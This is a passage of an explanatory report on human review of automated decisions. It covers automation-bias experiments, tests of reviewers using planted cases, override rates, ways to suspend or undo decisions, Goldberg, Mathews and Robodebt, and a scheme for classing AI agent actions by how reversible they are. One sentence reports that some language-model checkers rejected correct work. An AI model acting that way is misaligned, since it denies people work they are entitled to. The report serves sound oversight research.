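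One group of professionals decided without AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The third used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

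Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm, not automation bias. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The AI still influenced them enough that they passed on its discrimination, but they followed it too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

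Other people have followed AI recommendations much more readily. *BiasLab* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time, though without the AI they chose equally across groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes such variation to the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A deployer can't tell from the literature which way its own reviewers will err.

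### People, software and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

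People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which had the same design and equally accurate AI.

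| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment. In their data, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

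This complicates oversight laws, because deployers often buy software for tasks it does better than their staff. It also fits a 2024 trial of 50 physicians described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Today's models are much stronger, so the gap has probably grown in many tasks.

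### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made the best-known argument that human oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they rested on the assumption that people could oversee algorithms but seldom cited evidence for it.

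Evidence from policing and the courts suggests that human reviewers don't reliably catch errors. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges overrode risk scores, they often did so to detain people whom the scores recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. These results predate current AI models, but later experiments do little to contradict them.

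Green's second objection is that an agency can more easily introduce a bad system if people believe a reviewer will catch the errors, and it can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man over an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may never change any.

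One proposal keeps human reviewers but requires an agency to complete two stages before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. First, the agency must explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show experimentally that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. It would test lay people first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the staff who will do the work. Second, it must publish this report and obtain public approval. After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring overrides, for example for racial disparities.

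Under this scheme, Nora Brandt's city could not have let the software stop anyone's payments until it had tested whether its officials noticed mismatched wage records. The proposal is weaker outside government, because the public doesn't vote on a car lender's software. Public approval could also become a formality if few residents read the reports.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticize anyone who advertises a "human in the loop", and compare the phrase to greenwashing. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether any research shows it.

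### The case for human review

Defenders of human review reply that most experiments test it under bad conditions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants typically did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (*g* = −0.31).

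The positive figure is uncertain, because its 95% range runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and none of the experiments varied only feedback. But the reply is still worth taking seriously, since people can hardly learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback.

Another weakness of many experiments is that the person gets only the information the software has. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI the same facts about applicants as the professionals. This keeps the comparison clean but removes a real reviewer's main advantage, being able to phone the employer. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

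People and software also make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out. The result supports having people and software judge a case separately and then combining their answers, more than it supports the usual arrangement, in which one person decides whether to accept the software's answer.

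There is less evidence from ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, checked whether physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against blind copying in that setting, but the researchers planted no errors, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have caught any. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from working with AI, usually on short-term measures and with inconsistent definitions of success.

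Some defenders of human oversight think accuracy is too narrow a test. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links oversight to accountability and empathy as well as bias correction. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, considers human judgment indispensable in ambiguous cases. An applicant whose income fell because she was caring for a dying parent may want a person to hear that, even if the decision stays the same.

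These replies show that review can work, but not that a particular deployer's review works. A deployer that keeps a reviewer mainly for dignity shouldn't present her as protection against errors. None of the replies refutes Green's demand for evidence before adoption, and most of the defenders could accept it.

### Planting cases with known answers

A deployer knows which mistakes matter and can collect its own evidence of whether reviewers catch them, even though the AI Act's rule on automation bias applies to providers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this division of responsibility as asymmetric.

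The most direct way to test reviewers is to mix files with known answers into their ordinary work. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray already face such tests. According to the EDPS, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns at once whether she caught them.

The national benefits agency with 25 reviewers could give each of them two test files a day about invented claimants. This would take about five hours of staff time a day in total and produce 1,000 results in 20 working days. The software's recommendation should be wrong in half the files and right in the other half, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get full marks on a test with only wrong recommendations. AI checkers can also reject too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses 4,551 judgments by language models checking other AI systems'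 work, and finds that long descriptions of procedure led some of them to reject correct work rather than miss errors.

The agency can also test automation bias directly by giving two groups of reviewers the same file, with a correct recommendation for one group and a wrong recommendation for the other. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second reach the right answer, the recommendation accounts for the difference.

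The planted errors should resemble the ones the software actually makes and include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 errors, and the tools together caught 93. The seven that every tool missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. People may do better, but a missing date of birth is probably harder for them to notice than an impossible one. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so it is unclear whether any of the tools would pass the break-even rule.

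If one reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, so the agency shouldn't rank its staff on such small samples. If all 25 reviewers together catch 300 of 500, the range for the group's rate narrows to about 56% to 64%.

Reviewers should know in advance that the agency plants test files, but not which files they are. The files must never trigger a real payment or letter. After each one, the reviewer should see the right answer, since feedback may help people learn when to trust the software. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

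### Checking real cases

Planted files test reviewers only on errors that someone thought to include. To find other errors, the agency can have an experienced colleague review a random sample of finished cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. When the two reviewers disagree, someone collects new evidence to find out who was right.

Two decisions can agree and still be wrong if both relied on the same bad record, such as the bakery's wages in Brandt's file. The agency should therefore verify some of the agreed cases too, by phoning the claimant or the employer.

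An agency should also have reviewers decide some randomly chosen cases without the system. Suppose the software alone is right in 95% of cases, reviewers alone in 88%, and reviewers with the software in 93%. An agency that compared only the last two figures would conclude that the arrangement works well. With all three, it can see that decisions are less accurate with reviewers than with the software alone, and can look into which correct decisions reviewers overturn and why. Reliably detecting a gap of two points takes about 2,200 cases in each group, but a gap of ten points takes only about 140, so even a small city can detect a large drop in accuracy.

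The time spent on each case is easy to record, but it is mainly useful for showing that a reviewer did not read the file. If a file takes two minutes to read and the reviewer approved it in nine seconds, she didn't read it. If she took ten minutes, she may have studied it or been away from her desk. A record of which documents she opened helps to distinguish the two.

Timing reviewers is more informative when the agency also plants errors in the files. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts containing nine financial figures, with a limit on how many it could look up. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. These percentages don't apply to people, but an agency could measure how its own staff's detection rate changes with time by allowing one, three or six minutes per file.

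*Counting the Bandages* also calculates when a full check is worth the time. If the check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours (600 minutes), the check is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. In decisions about people, the affected person bears much of the harm from a missed error, so a deployer that counts only its own staff's hours will check too little.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

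The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Many deployers will report it because their systems record it automatically. The rate alone isn't enough to judge whether review works, because it counts both justified and mistaken overrides.

Two invented agencies each handle 10,000 cases, and each has 55 overrides.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 800 |
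| Wrong outputs overturned | 45 | 48 |
| Right outputs overturned | 10 | 7 |
| Override rate | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Errors left after review | 15 | 759 |

Agency A's low override rate is good because its software is rarely wrong and its reviewers catch nine out of ten errors. Agency B's reviewers miss 94% of the errors, perhaps because they have 72 seconds for each case or fear having to defend an override.

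The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The system may be accurate, or officers may defer to it, and only checking the outcomes could show which. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a welfare tool called Avola, whose entry in a public register presents caseworkers as having the final say. A participant from a civil society group noted that the register could not show caseworkers' working conditions, such as time pressure or having to justify deviations in writing to quality assurance staff.

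A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors either. The American judges in Green's review regularly overrode risk scores, often for the worse. Green also objects to regulators' guidance that treats very frequent agreement as a sign of solely automated decision-making, because it encourages overrides whether or not they improve decisions. A 5% override target, for example, would force Agency A's reviewers to overturn at least 450 correct decisions.

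Checking whether the overrides were right is much more useful. If each decision is either right or wrong, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are justified. This is the break-even rule in another form, and it doesn't require knowing the software's error rate. In the first example, 380 of the reviewer's 680 overrides, or 56%, replaced a right decision with a wrong one. An auditor who checked 400 of them against fresh evidence would probably have discovered this. The same check would make Agency B look excellent, since 48 of its 55 overrides were justified, but its reviewers also missed 752 errors in the decisions they approved. The auditor therefore needs to check a sample of approvals too.

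## Suspending and undoing a decision

Finding a wrong decision helps the affected person only if someone can still undo it. A deployer can keep its decisions reversible in four ways:

- *Delay*: it waits before any decision takes effect, so that errors have time to surface.
- *Suspension*: it holds back the effect for a person who contests the decision, until someone has reviewed it.
- *Restoration*: it puts back what the decision took away.
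- *Compensation*: it gives the person something else, usually money, for a loss it can't put back.

Paying Nora Brandt the €480 her city owes her for four weeks of missed payments is restoration, because she should have had that money. If her landlord had evicted her and let the flat to someone else, the city could only compensate her for the loss.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. They were written for AI agents that change files and databases, but they are also a good test for a benefits office. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Brandt's case fails the last condition on day 17, when her landlord doesn't get the full rent.

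### Which way suits which decision

| Decision | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refusal | Review it quickly; a delay only makes the applicant wait | Offer the loan on the original terms; pay any extra cost of borrowing elsewhere |
| Benefit cut | Keep paying until the review ends | Pay the missed money, plus fees and interest |
| Account block | Block only the risky transactions; review within hours | Restore access; pay for lost earnings |
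| Outgoing payment | Hold it until someone has checked it | Ask for the money back, which often fails |

Suspending a loan refusal does not help the applicant, because he still has no loan. The car lender can, however, hold the interest rate it was charging when it refused him. If it refused him in March, when it charged 6%, and admits the mistake in April, when it charges 7%, restoring his position means lending to him at 6%.

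A benefit cut is the clearest case for suspension, because the person is already receiving the money and the city can keep paying it. An account block is a harder case because a thief could empty the account in minutes if the bank waited, but the bank could stop transfers to new recipients and still let the customer pay her rent. Similarly, Uber could have held back a disputed fare without shutting the driver out.

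Most of the protection for outgoing payments has to come before the money is sent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists a settled financial transaction among the actions that nobody can undo. The recipient may return the money, but the sender can't count on it. If the recipient urgently needs the payment, the deployer could release part of it and check the rest.

Suspension costs much less than delay because it applies only to people who object. Suppose a city stops payments of €120 a week to 10,000 people, 400 of them object, and a review takes 30 days. Paying the 400 until their reviews end costs about €206,000. Delaying all 10,000 cuts by 30 days costs about €5.1 million. But suspension doesn't help people who never object, so a sensible city would combine a short delay for everyone with suspension for those who do.

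### Why welfare needs a hearing first

American courts have set rules for when the government must wait before taking something away. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), brought by New York City residents who had lost welfare payments or were about to lose them.

The city already had safeguards. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility had to discuss those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the aid should end, the city sent a letter with its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could send a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the decision, the aid stopped at once. A full hearing came later, and anyone who won it received all the aid that had been withheld.

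The Court held that the hearing had to come before aid stopped. Stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A person who has to find food each day has less time to fight the welfare office. A finding that someone did not qualify for welfare could also end their state medical aid. The rules required the later hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 working days after that, but lawyers conceded that officials didn't keep to these limits.

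The Court accepted that waiting would cost money. The state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, because they had no money to repay it. The state could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. The first hearing could also be informal, as long as recipients could speak for themselves, question witnesses, bring a lawyer, and get reasons from an impartial official. A state that kept paying until the full hearing would not need to hold an earlier one.

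Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying money that it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". This is true in some cases, but officials can't know which ones until they have heard both sides.

### Why disability benefits came out differently

Six years later, the Court refused to extend the rule. A man named Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency told him it thought his disability had ended and gave its reasons. He disputed this in writing, but his benefits stopped. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing first.

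Justice Lewis Powell's opinion, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), set out three factors that American courts still weigh:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

| Factor | *Goldberg* | *Mathews* |
|---|---|---|
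| Private interest | Welfare goes only to people in need | Disability benefits don't depend on need |
| Risk of error | Officials often have to judge whom to believe, and many recipients can't argue well in writing | Doctors' written reports usually settle the matter, and a representative can read the file and reply |
| Public cost | Prompt hearings can limit it | Substantial, since most people would use every appeal if benefits continued |

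The Court distinguished the two cases mainly because a disabled worker was more likely to get by on savings, a spouse's wages, food stamps or other aid until back pay arrived. Successful claimants received back pay in both cases, so it does not explain the difference.

This is the weakest part of the opinion. Powell acknowledged that more than a year passed between the end of benefits and a decision after a hearing, and that a disabled worker, unlike a dismissed employee, can rarely take a temporary job. Half of these workers' families had less than about $940 in liquid assets. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure.

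The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, but this covered only people who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. Across all denials, the rate was 12.2%. It fell to 3.3% when mistakes that the agency corrected at reconsideration, typically within two months, were excluded. Powell treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal. The overall rate also counts every decision that was never appealed as correct, which the MiDAS reviews showed to be an unsafe assumption.

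Both cases concern government, so they would not help an applicant to the car lender. Brandt's case is closer to *Goldberg*. Her city pays housing support on the basis of need, and the software matches names without anyone's input. She could settle the matter in a short conversation, so a hearing beforehand would be very valuable and put little burden on the city.

### Deriving a waiting time

Neither case fixes a number of days. In *Goldberg* the Court declined to call seven days' notice too short in general, though it thought that some cases might need more. A deployer can estimate a good waiting time from four quantities:

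- *e*, the share of decisions that are wrong
- *λ* (lambda), the rate at which errors surface per day
- *H*, the harm from each error that is still hidden when the decision takes effect
- *d*, the cost of one day's delay for each decision, right or wrong.

If λ is 0.1, roughly a tenth of the remaining errors come to light each day, because people write in or staff notice something. After *t* days, the share still hidden is exp(−λt), where exp is the exponential function. The expected cost per decision is therefore:

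cost = e × H × exp(−λt) + d × t

Waiting one more day costs *d* and prevents about e × H × λ × exp(−λt) of harm. The harm prevented shrinks every day, as fewer errors remain to be found. The deployer should stop waiting when the two are equal:

e × H × λ × exp(−λt) = d

Solving for *t* gives the best delay:

t = (1/λ) × ln(eHλ/d)

Suppose 4% of decisions are wrong, a hidden error costs €5,000, λ is 0.1 and a day's delay costs €2. Waiting initially prevents harm at a rate of €20 a day per decision. The best delay is 10 × ln(10) days, or about 23.

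| Days of delay | Errors still hidden | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | €200 | €0 | €200 |
| 7 | 50% | €99 | €14 | €113 |
| 14 | 25% | €49 | €28 | €77 |
| 23 | 10% | €20 | €46 | €66 |
| 40 | 2% | €4 | €80 | €84 |
| 60 | 0.2% | under €1 | €120 | about €120 |

The exact length of the wait has little effect on cost. Waiting 14 days costs €11 more per decision than waiting 23 days, while not waiting at all costs €134 more.

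If errors surface twice as fast, the best delay falls to 15 days. If they surface half as fast, it rises to 32. At still slower rates it eventually falls, reaching zero at λ = 0.01, where eHλ/d equals 1 and too few errors surface each day to justify waiting. Below that, the formula gives a negative number, which also means not waiting. In both cases, the deployer should instead try to raise λ, for example with clearer letters or spot checks.

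### When the formula misleads

The best delay depends heavily on what the deployer counts as a cost of delay. If 96% of a city's benefit cuts are right and each recipient gets €120 a week, a day's delay means paying ineligible people about €16.50 per decision. With *d* at €16.50, the best delay falls from 23 days to 2. But that money isn't wasted, since poor households spend it on rent and food. A city that counted only a tenth of it as a loss would wait 25 days. The city should make this political choice openly. In the United States, *Goldberg* limits the choice for welfare by requiring a hearing before benefits are cut, whatever delay the formula gives.

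Sometimes the delay hurts the person. A new claimant who waits 23 days for a first payment goes without money in the meantime, even if the software was right to approve her. For decisions in a person's favour, it is usually better to act at once and correct mistakes later.

Other harm starts as soon as the person hears of the decision. A letter accusing someone of fraud causes distress on the day it arrives, however long the agency waits to collect any money. *H* should include only the harm that waiting can still prevent. To prevent the rest, the agency has to check the accusation before sending it.

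The formula also assumes that every error will eventually surface. If 60% of errors never do, because the letters went to old addresses or nobody understood them, only the other 40% count in the calculation. The best delay is then 14 days, and €120 of expected harm per decision remains no matter how long the deployer waits.

Finally, €5,000 is an average. Most people might lose €500 while a few lose their homes. A deployer that knows which people have no savings can wait longer in their cases.

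### Robodebt

The Australian government cancelled its Robodebt decisions years after it had good reason to, and by then some of the harm was permanent. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the scheme raised debts between July 2015 and November 2019. The software spread the income in each person's tax records evenly over fortnights, then compared it with what the person had reported.

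Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have failed to report A$500 every fortnight while on benefits. Unless she produced evidence to the contrary, often from years earlier, the government could treat the difference as a debt. MiDAS made the same kind of mistake with quarterly wages.

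The government later admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

The scheme's early warnings included five rulings against it by Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* dates the first to 8 March 2017. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department did not appeal these rulings but continued to average incomes. An appeal would have made the cases public. A claimant could therefore win at the tribunal while the department kept using the same method against other claimants.

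The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) shows how much this delay mattered. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, had found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government carried out about 220,000 income reviews before then and about 929,000 afterwards, so stopping then would have avoided roughly four out of five. According to a summary of the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

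Restoring the money was comparatively easy. By the time the parties settled a class action, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected. The settlement added A$112 million, mainly for interest and the government's use of the money, or less than A$300 each for the roughly 394,000 people entitled to a share. The judge thought claims for distress would probably fail.

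Refunding robodebt payments could not undo all the harm. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that people had taken out loans, used credit cards or drained their pension savings to pay the debts. The debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the commission was confident there had been other such tragedies.

The commission's findings also reopened the settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that the claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024 and that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Claimants could choose a fixed payment due between October 2026 and March 2027 or an individual assessment with payments from mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

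About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The settlement averages A$3,800 for each of them. SBS puts the number affected at about 450,000, though some may not have been eligible. Compensation that people must claim has the same weakness as a right to contest, because people who missed the final registration date in May 2026 get nothing from the settlement. SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.763 billion the government had unlawfully claimed.

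The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that, where the law allows, staff neither start nor continue collecting a debt that is under review or in dispute. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. Suspension suits debts because the state can still collect the money later if the debt turns out to be real.

### What a reversal has to reach

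Cancelling a decision in the deployer's system may not undo its effects elsewhere. Suppose Brandt's city had told a health scheme that she no longer qualified for support, passed a supposed overpayment to a debt collector, and used both claims to calculate a score that predicts fraud. Restarting her payments would not correct any of these.

| Where the decision went | What stays wrong | What the city has to do |
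|---|---|---|
| Its own records | The link to the other Nora Brandt's wages | Remove the link and block the same match in future |
| Copies sent to others | The health scheme and the debt collector treat her as ineligible | Send a correction and get confirmation that they acted on it |
| Scores built on it | A "previous overpayment" raises her fraud score | Recalculate the score and review decisions that used it |
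| Training records | Her file is an example of a correct cut | Change the label before retraining the model |

In Europe, Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The city can do this only if it recorded what it sent to whom. Telling the debt collector may not be enough, because the collector may have passed the debt to a credit agency.

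Scores are easier to miss because nobody sends out corrections for them. If the fraud score rose from 20 to 65 because of the supposed overpayment, the city needs to know which later decisions used the higher score. It should therefore store with each decision the versions of the scores and records used to make it.

One mislabelled file will barely change a model, but many files with the same error can. In the earlier example, 400 of the 10,000 decisions to stop payments were wrong, and objections corrected only 26. If the city retrains its software on these results, the software will learn from the other 374 that wages recorded under the same name are good grounds for stopping payments. Testing won't reveal the problem if the test files come from the same records, because repeating the mistake will count as correct. The city should relabel reversed cases and keep them in the training data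 so that the model can learn to recognise false matches. It should also check a random sample of uncontested cases before retraining.

Restoring an old copy of a file can erase changes made since the copy was saved. If Brandt reported a new phone number on day 20, and the city restores her file from a day 1 backup, the new number is lost. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone had edited after an AI agent's mistake. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where the person and the agent had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

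An auditor can check this by picking 20 reversed decisions and asking each organization that received the original decision what its records now say about the person. If a debt collector still lists Brandt as owing money, the city has not finished reversing its decision.

### Undoing what an AI agent did

An *AI agent* is software that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as reading files, changing records and sending emails. If it misreads a wage record in its first step, it may take nine more steps before anyone notices. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed sorting an agent's actions in advance by whether someone can undo them.

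Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. The examples here are invented.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example at a benefits agency | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a wage file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing an internal draft | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Booking an interpreter who charges for cancellations | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
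| R3, hard to recover | Another person or an outside process | Locking a claimant out of her account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Telling a landlord that his tenant's support has ended | Never act alone |

An action's class can depend on when the agent takes it. If an agent marks a payment for stopping a week before the payment is due, an official can remove the mark and nobody outside will notice. On the day the rent is due, the same action may cause someone to lose her home.

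Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending information to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting the message doesn't make the reader forget it. For decisions about people, their stricter view is safer. A landlord who reads that a tenant has lost her support may start looking for a new tenant before the correction arrives.

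Even careful people find it hard to assign the classes. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings in their own draft list, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the list, and 67 were higher. An undo function may also fail in practice. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A deployer should therefore test each undo procedure under its own working conditions before letting an agent rely on it.

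*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that undo an agent's actions after something goes wrong. SagaLLM (2025) prepares an undo step for each action when it plans the work, and runs these steps in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions for a separate "undo agent" to reverse. Zhai and colleagues propose going back only to the earliest step that conflicts with the corrected instructions and keeping the work before it. In 1,008 simulated runs, this gave results about as good as starting again and wasted less than a tenth as many steps.

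They also argue that irreversible steps remain a problem however intelligent the agent is, since even a better planner can't unsend an email. The deployer therefore has to change the tools or the order of work. It could give the agent a "send tomorrow" function, so that an official can cancel a message before it goes out, and make letters to outsiders the last step, after the waiting period.

When an official undoes a chain, the screen should show which effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* describes an undo window that lists the steps the system would reverse and marks those it can't. Without this, an official might press "undo", see the claimant's file return to normal, and not realise that the landlord still has the letter.

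Requiring approval before risky steps adds work for reviewers. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks and counted 1,904 requests for approval, about 1.6 per task. At that rate, an agency with 2,000 cases a day would get about 3,150 requests a day, and its reviewers would soon approve them without reading them. If the agent prepares all the irreversible steps in a case and presents them together at the end, an official can check them in one review, with the whole file in front of her.

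## Reviewing a decision when someone contests it

Deployers often learn of a mistake only when the affected person writes to them. The official who handled Nora Brandt's letter found the error by comparing two records, but she could just as easily have rerun the same software and replied that the decision was correct.

### The procedure

| Step | What the city should do | How the step becomes a formality |
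|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the contest | Accept it by letter, phone or online, and say who will answer and when | It accepts only a web form with no option for "this isn't me" |
| 2. Consider suspension | Decide the same day whether to keep paying during the review | Nobody considers it until the review is over |
| 3. Assign a reviewer | Choose someone who had no part in the decision and can change it | The first official's deputy gets the file, with her boss's conclusion on top |
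| 4. Gather evidence | Ask Brandt what is wrong, and phone the bakery | It demands a document she can't get and closes the case when none arrives |
| 5. Decide afresh | Ask whether she qualifies for support | It asks whether the software followed its rules |
| 6. Give reasons | Answer the points she raised | It sends everyone the same letter about a "careful review" |
| 7. Correct the record | Remove the false match everywhere it went | It restarts the payments and leaves the match in place |
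| 8. Look for the same error | Search for other payments it stopped on a name alone | It treats her case as a one-off |

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) set out much of this procedure in unusual detail. The state has since revised the draft, but it remains a useful model. The draft required that people be able to say why they want a review, dispute particular facts and attach evidence, at any hour and without opening a new account.

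Gathering evidence is hard for Brandt because she has to prove that something did not happen. She has no document showing that she never worked at a bakery in another town. The bakery's payroll shows its employee's date of birth, but the bakery has no reason to give that to a stranger, while the city can get it with one phone call. Under Colorado's draft, a person's statement that the data is wrong is enough if the deployer got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it.

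To decide the case afresh, the reviewer has to work out what kind of mistake the person is alleging. Colorado's draft distinguishes software that malfunctioned from software that worked as designed but lacked important information or relied on the wrong factors. If the software malfunctioned, the deployer can repair it and run the case again. If it lacked information, running it again will produce the same answer, so a person has to read the new evidence. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord's software counts rental violations against a tenant but has no record that an investigation cleared her of some of them, so checking the software for a malfunction would not reveal the mistake.

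Another example in the draft is less convincing. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum, and may stop there. This check would detect a technical fault, but not a score that is low because a credit agency confused the customer with someone else. The customer may not know which of these happened when he asks for a review.

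He could ask for the underlying data to be corrected, and the shop would have to decide again using the correct data. But Colorado's correction right doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A person can correct a debt wrongly listed as his, but not a prediction that he will default. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the state in October 2026, argues that the rules should treat objections to the data and objections to the inference separately. Someone may accept every fact in the file and still dispute what the deployer inferred.

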